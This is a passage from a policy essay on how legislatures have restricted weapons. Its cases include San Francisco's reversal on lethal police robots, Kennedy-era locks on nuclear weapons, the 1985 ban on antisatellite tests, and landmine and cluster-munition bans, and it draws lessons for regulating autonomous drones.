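The ban is narrower than Peskin's first sentence because it lets the police use robots for non-deadly force. Oakland's police ended up with a similar distinction. Fortune (2022) reported that after a public backlash they dropped a plan to arm robots with shotguns but still intended to fit them with pepper spray. San Francisco's board also sent a copy of the robot clause back to the rules committee for more discussion, but there is no sign that the committee acted on it.

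### What changed in a week

Public attention grew between the two votes, but no important new information about the robots emerged. The first vote attracted national press coverage, and protesters gathered outside City Hall on 5 December. Supervisor Dean Preston, who had voted against the policy, put their number at over 100 in a press release, *Following Local and International Outcry, San Francisco Reverses Course*. EFF, a digital rights group, gave residents a message to send to their supervisors. Supervisor Gordon Mar switched sides, saying he had grown "increasingly uncomfortable" with the precedent for other cities, according to POLICE Magazine's *San Francisco Officials Change Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force* (2022).

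Five supervisors changed their position: Mar, Peskin, Connie Chan, Myrna Melgar and Ahsha Safai. The protesters may have faced less opposition on the board than the first vote suggests. Before voting for the policy in November, Chan, Mar and Melgar had supported a failed amendment by Hillary Ronen, one of the policy's three opponents. The minutes do not record what her amendment would have changed. But if Chan, Mar and Melgar already had doubts about the policy, they and its three opponents made up a majority of the board.

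The procedure also helped, because AB 481 requires approval by ordinance and San Francisco's supervisors must vote on an ordinance twice, as the ACLU of Northern California's *Lessons from San Francisco's Killer Robot Debate* points out. Most of the outcry came after the first vote, although the draft was already public. If one vote had been enough, the permission would have become law, and opponents would have had to persuade the board to reopen the matter.

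Whether the police should be able to kill people with a robot is largely a moral question, and residents didn't need to attend hearings to have a legitimate view on it. The policy went through 11 public hearings and received more than 43 recommendations, according to the San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Use Policy* (2023). A few days of headlines about "killer robots", a phrase that suggests a machine acting on its own, then had more influence than months of committee work. A sceptic could say that the board gave in to a scare, which is a fair complaint about the order of events.

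### The police argument

The San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022) called lethal robots a last resort for a time when mass violence was becoming more common. The department had no plans to mount guns on the robots. In an extreme case, a robot would carry an explosive charge to breach a building with a violent or armed person inside. The charge would be meant to disorient or incapacitate that person but could also kill them.

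The vote had a precedent in Dallas, where police in 2016 used a robot carrying explosives to kill a sharpshooter who had killed five officers. One of San Francisco's robots is the same model. Sending a robot spares officers from walking into gunfire, and a person still decides whether to kill. Police may already shoot someone who poses an imminent threat to life, so they could reasonably ask why they should have to risk an officer's life to do it.

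Opponents worried about how operating a robot from a distance would affect an officer's decision to kill. Jennifer Tu of the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation that monitors AB 481, told Mission Local that hurting someone through a video screen is very different from hurting someone in front of you. The ACLU has warned that an operator who sees less of the scene is more likely to use force wrongly or on the wrong person.

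The police argument is strong for a case like Dallas, but the policy would also have covered any other imminent threat to life that officers believed they could not end otherwise, which could describe many armed standoffs. The board could have limited the permission to an attacker who had already killed and was still shooting. That would have kept the option for the situations the police described, though it would not have satisfied people who objected to robots killing at all.

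### San Francisco since the ban

The ban is still in force. The San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy*, as posted in 2026, contains the sentence the board added. In 2025 the only ground robots the police used outside training were small throwable ones with cameras, which they sent in seven times to find suspects. The ban seems to have made little difference to police work in an ordinary year, although the police had wanted the option for rare emergencies.

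Public attention did not last. 48 Hills (2024) reported that Preston had complained about the department's failure to produce its annual report for 2023. By then, voters had passed a measure promoted by Mayor London Breed that let police adopt many new technologies without the board's approval, though AB 481 still applied. In September 2024 the board approved a separate policy for police drones, and by March 2026 the department had 98 of them.

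The San Francisco Police Department's *AB 481 2025 Annual Report* (2026) states that the department held two public meetings on its 2025 report and received no public feedback at either. The full report, the department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy 2025 Annual Report* (2026), describes the use of submachine guns in 2024 instead of 2025, a mistake that a close reader might have noticed. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Resolution No. 390-26* (2026) records that the supervisors approved the report 11–0 in June. The ban remains in place even though public attention has faded, because the police would need another public vote to remove it.

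### AB 481 in the rest of California

Elsewhere, compliance has been poor. For *California law enforcement agency compliance with AB 481*, Lindsay-Poland and Tu (2026) checked the websites of all 58 county sheriffs and the 50 largest city police departments. Only seven sheriffs and 16 police departments had posted a policy and every annual report since 2022. At least 12 agencies had posted no report. Both researchers work for the American Friends Service Committee, which campaigns on the issue, and a council may have seen a report that was never posted. But the Los Angeles City Controller found problems too, concluding in *LAPD's Compliance with Military Equipment State Law AB 481* that the city's police failed to track grenades and tear gas effectively or to explain when and why they used military equipment.

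Police can also comply while revealing little. Some agencies count a rifle as "used" only when an officer fires it, not when an officer points it at someone. About half of the sheriffs exclude some or all of their assault rifles from their reports, according to the ACLU of Northern California and American Friends Service Committee's *AB 481 Requirements and Implementation Regarding Military Equipment* (2025). The American Friends Service Committee (2022) found that many of the first policies described who could use the equipment instead of what they could use it for. In 2022 one of its researchers told Fortune that many approved policies were vague about armed robots, and that some departments might assume they had permission. San Francisco's board could ban lethal robots partly because Peskin had raised a question that the first draft did not address.

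Some councils have used their power. Santa Cruz ordered its police to add standard-issue assault rifles to the regulated list, according to the American Friends Service Committee's *California Law Enforcement Agencies in Violation of State Law on Military Equipment*. In 2026 Richmond's council left its police equipment report undecided after residents urged members to reject it, the Grandview Independent reported. Other councils approve what the police ask for, sometimes without discussion. In Chico, the four more conservative members outvoted the three more progressive ones in March 2026, as they had a year earlier, according to the public radio station NSPR (2026). It is unclear how often California councils refuse equipment outright.

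Public attention does not always lead a council to restrict police weapons. In December 2025, after police had fired foam projectiles at protesters and journalists, the Los Angeles city council voted 8 to 4, with three members absent, against banning the launchers and tear gas (McDonald and Jany, 2025, *Council rejects ban on LAPD weapons*). The police chief argued that the weapons gave officers an alternative to deadly force, according to LAist's *LAPD can continue to use military weapons, foam bullets and tear gas*. Los Angeles officers already relied on these weapons, whereas San Francisco's had never attacked anyone with a robot, and a council can more easily refuse a proposed use than take away equipment the police can say they need.

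### What is missing for military weapons

AB 481 requires the police to seek approval. If San Francisco's supervisors had not approved a policy, the department would have lost its legal authority to use the robots. By contrast, if Congress does nothing about autonomous weapons, the Pentagon continues under its own directive. Germany's defence ministry must also get approval first, but it has to return to the budget committee when it needs more money, whereas San Francisco's police have to seek approval again when they want to use the robots for a new purpose.

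The supervisors also had a public text that described a specific use in plain words. Residents could form an opinion about a robot killing a suspect without a definition of autonomy. Germans had no such text to react to before the vote on attack drones, partly because of military secrecy. An enemy could exploit details of a drone's sensors or its resistance to jamming, but would learn much less from a sentence stating whether the drone may attack a target that no operator has chosen.

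Pressure from local voters is the part of the San Francisco case that would be hardest to reproduce for military systems. San Franciscans could imagine a police robot on their own street, and they could call the supervisor who had voted for it. People abroad who face drone strikes usually have no representative in Congress, and so few American voters follow the subject that a protest of about 100 people would hardly worry a member.

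A national legislature could still copy the procedure. It could require the defence ministry to state plainly and publicly whether each weapon may choose its own targets, and to obtain a vote before changing that. Except in emergencies, it could hold a second vote a week or two later to give the public time to react. Going by California's experience, most of these votes would be routine and some of the reports would be late or incomplete. But a campaigner or journalist who spotted an alarming sentence would know how long they had to draw public attention to it before the final vote.

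## Two Cold War comparisons: locks on nuclear weapons and a ban on antisatellite tests

San Francisco's supervisors reversed themselves after a week of national headlines, but the members of Congress who pressed for locks on nuclear weapons in 1960 worked almost entirely in secret, without pressure from voters. The president eventually ordered more locks than they wanted. In 1985, after two years of open argument, Congress stopped the Air Force from testing a missile against satellites. In both Cold War cases, legislators changed what happened to a weapon that the armed forces already had or badly wanted, though neither dispute was about machines choosing targets.

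### American bombs on allied aircraft

In 1946 Congress gave custody of nuclear weapons to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The armed forces took another 13 years to win custody of all the weapons they had deployed, according to *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a once-secret account by the Pentagon's Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy).

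By then the United States was also stationing weapons with its NATO allies. Allied crews flew the planes and manned the missiles, while American custodians were supposed to keep hold of the warheads, because US law barred foreign governments from possessing them. In 1958 defence officials assured the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear matters for both chambers of Congress, that the nuclear parts would stay separate from the aircraft and missiles. In January 1960 NATO's supreme commander decided to put allied strike forces on alert with complete weapons on board, and nobody told the committee at the time.

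That November and December, five of its members toured more than 15 nuclear sites in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. Chet Holifield, a California Democrat, led the group, and Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, went with them. At one airbase Agnew found American bombs on West German planes that were ready to take off. According to Gizmodo, he told an American guard to "shoot at those things" and not worry about it if the guard feared someone was about to misuse the bombs.

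Some missiles needed two keys to launch, one held by an American and the other by an allied officer. US custody of these missiles "hung by the thin thread" of one key, in the words of the Pentagon history. Holifield later called the arrangement "token custody". He worried about spies and saboteurs in countries with unstable governments, and about what he called a "Colonel's Revolt".

### The report and the locks

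Holifield sent the group's report to President Kennedy on 15 February 1961, less than four weeks after the inauguration. In its covering letter, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961) drew his attention to the dangers of accidental and unauthorised explosions under a "fictional" custody system. The report accused the Pentagon of failing to keep Congress informed, as the law required. It recommended, among other measures, a permissive action link, or coded lock, for the weapons in NATO Europe.

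Agnew had suggested such a device during the tour, and according to Holifield the weapons laboratories began developing it soon after the group came home. In April 1962 Kennedy approved more weapons for allied forces and told the Atomic Energy Commission to produce locks urgently. He ordered the purchase of the locks on 6 June in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962).

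Feaver (2017), a political scientist, told the Senate that these locks make a weapon inert for anyone who steals it or tries to use it without permission. A nuclear weapon must be armed before it can explode, and the lock prevents arming until someone enters the correct code. A rebellious colonel who seized an airbase and its bombs could not arm them without the code. In a war, a higher headquarters would send the code with the order to use the weapon.

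Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, described the first versions in a memo attached to the order. Bombs and longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that opened only when it received a preset code. Older bombs that were hard to refit would get a combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, which they needed to explode. Crews would keep the plugs for these bombs and for short-range missiles in safes that could destroy their contents. Wiesner had no hardware for the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon small enough for front-line infantry.

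He acknowledged that although the locks would deter soldiers from using a weapon without orders, an organised group that captured one might eventually find a way round the lock. He also noted that commanders could choose which level of command held the number that opened it. If they gave the number to the American custodian at the airbase, control would be the same as before the locks. The lock therefore enforced whatever rule the president made about who held the number.

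Wiesner offered Kennedy five options. The smallest covered the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and the allied aircraft on alert, for about $3 million. Kennedy chose the largest, which covered every weapon in NATO commands, including those held only by American forces, for about $23 million. Installation was due to finish in August 1964. In March 1963, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the programme the highest national priority.

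The committee thought this went too far. In September 1962, in a closed session recorded by the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), Holifield told General Lyman Lemnitzer, who was about to take command in Europe, that locks on American ships might only cause delay. Lemnitzer agreed. If a nuclear explosion destroyed a headquarters or cut its communications, American troops could be left with weapons they could not use. Armies that want drones to keep working under jamming make much the same argument today. The committee had wanted protection against allies and saboteurs, but the president also wanted protection against American officers.

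### How much credit the committee deserves

According to the Pentagon history, the committee's report "just might have provided the decisive blow" in the military's loss of control over nuclear weapons. The history also describes the timing as lucky, because Kennedy was already reviewing NATO policy. In April 1961 he approved a directive based on a review that recommended quickly securing deployed weapons against unauthorised use. Another review, under General Earle Partridge, found the safeguards on weapons under American control adequate but called for steps to prevent the seizure of those assigned to allies, according to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* (2020), which reposts a commentary by the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents.

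State Department officials were less impressed with the report. They wrote that members had gone to Europe and found "what many of them hoped to find", and complained that the committee was straying into foreign policy. The first criticism has some basis, because members had been arguing about custody for months before the trip. But Wiesner, in his memo, and Kennedy both treated the danger as real.

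The committee probably deserves most of the credit for raising the problem early and getting the laboratories to work on it. But Congress passed no law requiring the locks, and a president who disliked the idea could have ignored the report.

### Why the committee could find out

The law gave the Joint Committee, made up of nine senators and nine representatives, unusual powers. It could act on legislation and hire technical experts. From 1954 the Defense Department had to keep it "fully and currently informed" of all the department's nuclear activities, which the committee took to include pending decisions. From 1958, military nuclear agreements with allies had to wait 60 days before taking effect, during which the two chambers could block them. Under the three recent laws on autonomous weapons, Congress mostly learns of decisions after they are made.

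The committee could also get its way without a vote. In 1960 the administration wanted to put nuclear-armed American Genie rockets on British fighters. The committee objected strongly, and the plan stalled, then lapsed that summer for lack of money.

Members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy saw more than some parts of the executive did. State Department officials had to ask the Pentagon about its technical custody arrangements with allied forces, because it had never volunteered the information. When Kennedy decided to resume sending weapons to allied units, his national security adviser and the deputy defence secretary took part in a briefing for Holifield and senior committee members, recorded in *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962).

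The committee also had the knowledge to judge what it heard. Its consultants Agnew and John Foster both came from laboratories that designed nuclear weapons, Foster from Livermore. The physicist John Wheeler and the economist Oskar Morgenstern served on other advisory panels. Committee members stayed for years. Holifield and Melvin Price, who had warned in 1954 that the military would seek more and more control over nuclear weapons, were still members when the committee met with General Lemnitzer eight years later. Holifield told him that the committee had probably studied the matter longer than some of the president's advisers.

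Even so, officials often failed to keep the committee informed. Ramey, who ran the committee's staff, complained in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy* that the Pentagon reported only "significant" matters, and only after it had made a final decision. The committee did not officially learn of the two-key system until it asked. He also described how secrecy rules kept members from debating custody in public while officials leaked what suited them. Newspapers printed photographs of the two-key system while the Pentagon still classified it as secret.

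That secrecy also left most of Congress wrongly believing that the custody law was being followed, as Holifield admitted to Lemnitzer. Having eighteen well-informed members was much better than having none, but their colleagues had to take their word. Congress abolished the committee in 1977. The joint committee on AI that Ashley Deeks proposes would revive parts of the model. It would need similar rights to visit bases and hire engineers, because a right to receive reports would not have put Agnew on that airfield.

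### Authority that Eisenhower gave in advance

While the committee worried about allied colonels, American commanders held a much larger power. In May 1957 President Eisenhower approved guidelines that let senior officers use nuclear weapons without asking him if an attack left no time or no means to reach him. The National Security Council's 1956 *Basic National Security Policy* had left the president to decide what authority to give in advance.

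Burr (2001), a historian at the National Security Archive, published the detailed instructions, which officials revised until May 1960. They covered several commanders, including the heads of the Strategic Air Command and of US forces in Europe and the Atlantic. The instructions allowed a nuclear response even to a conventional attack. If Soviet-led tanks and infantry had overrun American troops in West Germany, the European commander could have replied with nuclear weapons. His authority to do so lasted only until he could reach the president or a successor.

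Eisenhower worded the instructions carefully because he did not want anyone to assume the authority to use nuclear weapons through accident or misinformation. He also insisted that only six or seven top commanders read them, and that each certify he had shown them to nobody else. The instructions stayed secret for more than 20 years. According to Burr, the first published reference to them may date from 1983. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) provided documentary proof. The documents suggest that Kennedy and Johnson kept the instructions in force, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*.

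It is unclear whether anyone in Congress knew of the instructions. The Pentagon's legal duty to inform the Joint Committee seems to have covered them, but the details of who was allowed to know were still classified in 2001. In 1976 Gerald Miller, a retired admiral, told a congressional hearing that he was "unable to confirm the allegations" about Eisenhower, according to *Pre delegation authority*, an encyclopedia entry. Congress then held no hearing on the authority to launch nuclear weapons until November 2017 (Jacobson, 2018, *Q&A*).

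Members of Congress who visited an airbase could see a bomb under a German plane's wing, but not the order in a commander's safe that gave him Eisenhower's advance authority to use nuclear weapons. The locks would not have stopped a commander who had both that authority and the codes. Much of what determines a drone's autonomy is similarly hard to see on a visit: a software setting, a rule about when to switch it on, and an officer's permission to do so.

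### The missile that hit a satellite

The dispute over the antisatellite missile was a more conventional fight over money. An F-15 fighter launched the missile at high altitude. Its last stage was a homing vehicle, shaped like a tin can, that needed no explosive. The vehicle found a satellite by its heat, steered with 63 small rocket motors and rammed the satellite at about 15,000 miles an hour, according to The Aviationist's *Celestial Eagle Flight* (2025).

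In January 1984 the Air Force fired an antisatellite missile at an empty point in space. Congress then banned tests against real objects until March 1985 and allowed up to three after that, according to the Los Angeles Times (1985). Congress also required President Reagan to certify that he was negotiating in good faith with the Soviet Union to limit such weapons, and that testing was necessary to avert "clear and irrevocable harm" to national security. Reagan sent the certificate on 20 August 1985 (White House, 1985), and on 13 September a missile destroyed Solwind, an American research satellite 345 miles up. The certificate was a formality, since the president judged his own good faith. The choice of target also annoyed some scientists, because Solwind was still sending data about the sun. Physics Today reported that they and the Air Force disagreed drastically about the satellite's value.

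Congress went further that December. In a large spending bill, it banned any test of the missile against an object in space until 30 September 1986, and it later extended the ban. The Senate had opposed a ban in May, voting 74 to 9 to allow three more tests and 51 to 35 against a ban proposed by John Kerry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Backs Final Tests of Anti-Satellite Weapon*. But the House wanted a ban, and the bill funded so much of the government that Reagan could hardly veto it over one missile.

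The Soviet Union had its own moratorium on antisatellite weapons, which helped the ban's supporters. Moscow warned that it would end the moratorium if the Americans hit a target in space, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Make a ‘Star Wars’ Threat of Own*. In 1986 Peace Magazine described the moratorium as still in force, and called the two policies together the first significant mutual limit on the arms race since the SALT II treaty of 1979. Opponents answered that a freeze favored the Soviet Union, which already had a working antisatellite weapon and would be left with the only one. This objection was serious, but a Soviet test would have given Congress an obvious reason to lift the ban.

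The Air Force planned to get around the ban by pointing the missile at stars, whose heat its sensor could detect. The aim was "to maintain at least some momentum", according to an official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Plan to Continue ASAT Testing Reported*. Such tests were legal, and the Air Force flew two in 1986. But they could not show that the missile would work against a satellite, because a star does not move past at orbital speed and the missile could not hit one.

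Accounts differ on who ended the programme. 19FortyFive writes that Congress killed it in 1988, but the Reagan administration formally cancelled it that year, after costs had risen and technical problems had persisted. The White House (1986) had already acknowledged the cost and technical problems and blamed many of them on the test ban. A year later, the White House (1987) was still asking Congress to lift the ban. Congress probably did not end the programme alone, but it made an already troubled programme slower and harder to defend.

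### What made the ban enforceable

Congress banned a particular event, the test, so it did not have to define an antisatellite weapon or understand its software. The Air Force could not hide a test, because it required a fighter, an expensive missile and something in orbit to hit, and other countries could track the target and the debris. Members could count tests, so they could allow exactly three in one year and none in the next. The ban restricted funding, so officials who ignored it would have broken spending law.

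The test ban also worked because generals were unlikely to rely on a missile that had struck a satellite only once. Stopping the tests was therefore almost as effective as refusing to buy the weapon.

The ban covered only one named missile, however, and did not automatically extend to other devices that could hit a satellite. A test's label could also affect which restrictions applied. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Star Wars’ Foes in Congress Try to Block Testing* reported that the administration described two planned tests for Reagan's missile shield as antisatellite work so that a treaty limiting missile defences would not prohibit them.

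### Whether software has anything to count

A drone that chooses its own target looks the same in flight as one whose operator chose the target. Engineers can run the targeting software thousands of times on recorded video without launching anything, so foreign radar would have nothing to detect.

Congress could still ban spending on live tests in which a drone selects a target with no operator involved. Such a test is fairly easy to describe, and test ranges keep records. But the Air Force's star tests suggest that developers would keep an operator at the screen to approve each choice, collect all the data they needed and remove the approval step later. A ban could also make matters worse. The Air Force was not going to depend on an antisatellite missile it had barely tried, but an army short of drones might well use targeting software before anyone had tested it properly. Germany's decision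 to start training before testing ended suggests this risk.

The nuclear locks may be the more useful model. A drone could require a code before searching for targets by itself, and a headquarters could issue the code for a particular mission. Soldiers would enter the code before launch, so jamming could not block it. Each code would leave a record of who had allowed the autonomous mode, and a committee could ask how often that had happened. By contrast, the Senate committee's proposed ban on AI launching nuclear weapons depends on officials following it.

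A lock on a drone's autonomous mode would be weaker than the locks Kennedy ordered for nuclear weapons. It would control who could switch the mode on, but it would not stop the drone from choosing a bad target afterwards. The company that wrote the software could remove the lock in an update, and commanders could give the codes to every platoon, just as the codes for the nuclear locks could have gone to every custodian. Congress would need people who could open a drone, read its code and compare it with the version the Pentagon had described.

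## Landmines and cluster munitions: weapons that legislatures did restrict

The antisatellite ban covered a single American missile, but in the 1990s and 2000s some legislatures restricted whole classes of weapon. A few acted before governments had agreed to an international ban. Congress stopped American exports of antipersonnel landmines in 1992, five years before governments signed the Ottawa Treaty banning them. Belgium's parliament banned the mines outright in 1995 and cluster munitions in 2006.

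An antipersonnel mine explodes when someone steps on it or comes close. A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that scatters smaller bombs, called submunitions, over a wide area. Submunitions that fail to explode can kill people years later, much as mines do.

### Exports first, then use

Patrick Leahy, a Democratic senator from Vermont, wrote the moratorium on exports of antipersonnel landmines that Congress put into the defence act for fiscal 1993. *Landmines & Cluster Munitions*, from Leahy's office, describes it as the first law by any government to prohibit such exports. The moratorium was initially for one year, but in 1993 the Senate voted 100 to 0 to extend it, and Congress added three years. Leahy's Senate bill for the extension barred sales, transfers and export licences for "any antipersonnel landmine", so no official had to judge whether a particular buyer would use the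 mines responsibly.

The moratorium cost American industry very little. In the ten years before it, the State Department had approved ten commercial export licences worth $980,000 in total, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Landmines*. Foreign producers could take over the trade, but supporters mainly wanted to set an example. Other countries soon went further. In September 1995, according to the Congressional Record, Leahy told the Senate that Belgium had outlawed the mines, that France would stop making them and that Austria's forces would give them up. It is hard to tell how much the American example contributed, because campaigners were lobbying in many countries at once.

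Restricting American forces was harder. In August 1995 the Senate voted 67 to 27 for a one-year moratorium on US use, except in marked and monitored minefields along international borders (Los Angeles Times' *Senate OKs 1-Year Ban on Land Mines*). The measure became law in February 1996 but was to start only three years later. The armed forces used the delay to argue against it. Their main systems for scattering mines from aircraft and artillery mixed antipersonnel mines with antitank mines, so the moratorium would have removed two-thirds of their scatterable antitank capability. In May 1998 the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked Congress for relief, estimating that defending South Korea without the mines would take 17,000 more troops. Congress granted this later that year, and the moratorium on use never took effect.

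President Clinton had already refused to sign the Ottawa Treaty, and most members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee supported him, according to a Senate committee report. After that, American policy changed with the president. Barack Obama gave up antipersonnel mines outside Korea in 2014. Congress then barred the Pentagon from destroying its stocks until it finished a study of landmine policy, according to the Heritage Foundation (2022), a conservative think tank. Donald Trump cancelled Obama's policy in 2020. Joe Biden largely restored it in 2022, then sent antipersonnel mines to Ukraine in 2024.

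### Belgium's bans and the American one percent rule

Belgium had stopped making antipersonnel mines in 1990 and banned their transfer in 1993, so its parliament also gave up little by banning them altogether in 1995. Landmine Monitor's *Mine Ban Policy* calls the 1995 law the first comprehensive national ban in the world. The law covered production, purchase, sale, export, use and stockpiling. Belgium was also the first country to ban cluster munitions, in 2006. In March 2007 it prohibited investment in companies that make them, which extended the ban to banks and pension funds. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that campaigns for such laws, believes they were crucial in the treaty negotiations. Each Belgian ban came two years before the text of the corresponding treaty, in 1997 and 2008, which is consistent with PAX's view.

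In September 2006 the US Senate voted 70 to 30 against an amendment by Leahy and Dianne Feinstein to keep cluster munitions away from concentrations of civilians. In December 2007 Congress restricted exports instead. The United States could supply cluster munitions only if no more than 1% of the submunitions failed to explode and the buyer agreed to use them solely against clearly defined military targets where no civilians were known to be present. Congress has repeated the rule in its yearly spending laws. A tester can count duds, so the 1% limit is much easier to apply than a standard such as "appropriate levels of human judgment".

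Most of the American stockpile failed the test. The main weapon that was supposed to pass was the CBU-105, a bomb whose submunitions use heat and laser sensors to find vehicles below and fire at them. The limit therefore favoured a weapon that picks its own targets within a small area. The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions makes a similar exception for weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, if each one can "detect and engage a single target object", meets a minimum weight, and can destroy or deactivate itself. Lawmakers wanted to protect civilians from unexploded bombs, and autonomy seemed to help with that.

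Saudi Arabia used CBU-105s in Yemen, where investigators found submunitions that had not exploded. In June 2016 the House voted 216 to 204 against an amendment that would have barred further transfers of cluster munitions to the Saudis. The manufacturer announced that August that it would end production.

### Why legislators were willing

Mines caused injuries that everyone could recognise. ICBL's *Why the Ban* says the groups that founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992 had seen the effects themselves. They could photograph a farmer who had lost a leg and point to the mine as the cause. These conditions were nearly those in which fire-alarm oversight works, except that the victims were mostly foreigners, so the campaigners had to speak for them.

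The campaigners also supplied simple figures. According to the Congressional Record, Senator Bob Kerrey told his colleagues in 1997 that mines would kill more than 26,000 people that year. Kerrey's total must have included the injured, because Reuters had given that number for people killed or maimed, and his other figure, one person killed or injured every 22 minutes, comes to about 24,000 a year. The error did not weaken the case much. In Austria, a Red Cross campaign collected 120,000 signatures for a ban that became law at the start of 1997, Human Rights Watch reports.

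The law's scope was also fairly easy to define. The Ottawa Treaty applies to mines designed to be exploded by "the presence, proximity or contact of a person". It leaves out most anti-vehicle mines, which made it easier for armies to accept.

Many officers thought they could do without antipersonnel mines. In 1996, 15 retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who led the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, publicly urged President Clinton to ban them. Serving commanders disagreed because they wanted the mines to defend South Korea, and they won. Congress banned exports that hardly anyone needed but backed down over mines that the Pentagon said would save soldiers' lives.

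### Belgium's resolution on autonomous weapons

Belgium seemed a likely candidate to ban autonomous weapons too. Human Rights Watch (2018) pointed to the earlier bans and warned that once these weapons existed, it might be too late to stop their use. On 19 July 2018 the Belgian Chamber of Representatives adopted its *Résolution visant à interdire l'utilisation, par la Défense belge, de robots tueurs* (2018) with 126 votes in favour, none against and 12 abstentions.

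The resolution asked the government to do four things:

- help work out an internationally recognised definition of killer robots;
- seek a worldwide ban on using killer robots and totally automated armed drones;
- make sure that Belgian forces never used killer robots in military operations;
- support civilian robotics.

The first and third requests are hard to reconcile, because they asked the government to renounce a weapon that nobody had yet defined. The sponsors, all from the governing parties, acknowledged that there was no universal definition and that experts had told them fully autonomous weapons did not exist. Buysrogge, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *Proposition de résolution visant à interdire l'utilisation, par la Défense belge*, also stressed that they did not want to slow research. Members could therefore support the resolution without giving up any weapon, contract or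 research programme.

A resolution of this kind has no legal force. Stop Killer Robots' *Parliamentary actions in Europe* noted after the committee stage that it would still have to become law, although one member, Hendrik Bogaert, thought "the political decision has been made". The defence committee then rejected a first bill to add killer robots to Belgium's list of prohibited weapons. Kris Verduyckt, a Flemish socialist, introduced another in September 2019. *Proposition de loi modifiant la loi du 8 juin 2006* (Verduyckt, 2019) complained that, despite the resolution, Belgium had called for a non-binding political declaration at the talks in Geneva.

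Verduyckt's bill, which would have put autonomous weapons on the same list as landmines and cluster munitions, got furthest. Committee members approved its main provision by 9 votes to 4 in April 2024, according to the committee's report, *Proposition de loi modifiant la loi du 8 juin 2006* (Ponthier, 2024). Verduyckt said the bill covered only offensive weapons that target people. Peter Buysrogge, the 2018 resolution's main author, opposed it, arguing that Belgium now needed autonomous air defences and that it was often very hard to tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. His party, the Flemish nationalist N-VA, asked for a second reading, but parliament dissolved for elections before it could take place.

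The Greens revived the bill in the next parliament, and in March 2025 the committee rejected it by 12 votes to 4. Opponents argued that Ukraine needed such weapons, that a Belgian ban would not restrain Russia, and that the Belgian arms maker FN Herstal was already working on them. Staf Aerts, who wrote the bill, asked whether the same reasoning would justify chemical weapons if Russia used them. He also quoted the head of the Belgian armed forces, who had told the committee in writing that he favoured a ban on autonomous weapon systems. The later *Proposition de loi modifiant la loi du 8 juin 2006* (Ponthier, 2025) reports that Aerts repeatedly asked the governing parties to explain their vote and got no answer. By then, Verduyckt's own party had joined the government.

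Belgium has kept part of the 2018 position. Its government supports meaningful human control and has co-sponsored United Nations resolutions on autonomous weapons since 2023, according to the Belgian Foreign Ministry's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems and the GGE* (2025). It favours a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. In January 2025, parliament's defence committee backed arming Belgium's large surveillance drones, with an amendment to keep them under human control (Belga News Agency's *Belgian parliament committee approves plan to arm military drones*). Like the 2018 text, this was a resolution, and no Belgian law specifically prohibits a weapon that chooses its own targets.

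### Parliaments that changed their minds

Congress's 1% limit on unexploded submunitions did not stop the first large transfer of cluster munitions to a country that urgently wanted them. In July 2023, the year after Russia's full-scale invasion, Biden decided to send Ukraine cluster shells that, by the Pentagon's estimate, left up to 2.35% of their submunitions unexploded. He used a waiver in the law on foreign aid to get around the limit. Members of the House tried three times to stop such transfers, losing by 147 votes to 276 that July, 160 to 269 in September, and 129 to 284 in June 2024. The administration had a serious argument for sending the shells, since Russia was already using cluster munitions and Ukraine, which was short of ordinary shells, wanted to fire these on its own territory.

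Lithuania's parliament voted in July 2024 to leave the cluster munitions treaty, which no country had done before. The next year, five parliaments voted to leave the Ottawa Treaty on landmines.

| Parliament | Treaty | Date | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 18 July 2024 | 103 | 1 | 9 |
| Latvia | Landmines | 16 April 2025 | 66 | 14 | 2 |
| Lithuania | Landmines | 8 May 2025 | 107 | 0 | 3 |
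| Estonia | Landmines | 4 June 2025 | 81 | 1 | 0 |
| Finland | Landmines | 19 June 2025 | 157 | 18 | 0 |
| Poland (lower house) | Landmines | 25 June 2025 | 413 | 15 | 3 |

All five countries border Russia or its ally Belarus, and their governments wanted every available means of slowing an invasion. They also had reason to act before any attack. A country can leave the Ottawa Treaty six months after giving notice, but if it is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over.

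The prospect of war had changed the judgment about the mines' military value, although they were no safer for civilians and campaigners were still arguing against them. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the treaty, so the threat did not make withdrawal inevitable. About 160 countries remain members.

These votes suggest that a weapons ban may not be permanent even after a parliament has passed it. But legislatures still controlled the outcome, because governments had to ask them for a public vote, members knew exactly which weapon they were permitting, and opponents could vote no. The Pentagon can widen what Directive 3000.09 allows without such a vote.

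### Whether the precedent transfers

Campaigners can make a better case from the mine treaty than opponents sometimes admit. An antipersonnel mine is a crude machine that attacks without an operator's decision, and the treaty defines it by what sets it off. For example, a soldier who fires a Claymore, a mine that sprays steel balls in one direction, by hand complies with the treaty, but one who connects it to a tripwire does not. A law on autonomous weapons could copy this by prohibiting attacks on people whom a sensor has detected but no operator has selected. It could leave out missile defences, as the mine treaty leaves out antivehicle mines. Bogaert suggested a similar distinction between human and material targets in the Belgian committee, and the EU's research funding exclusion also singles out strikes against humans.

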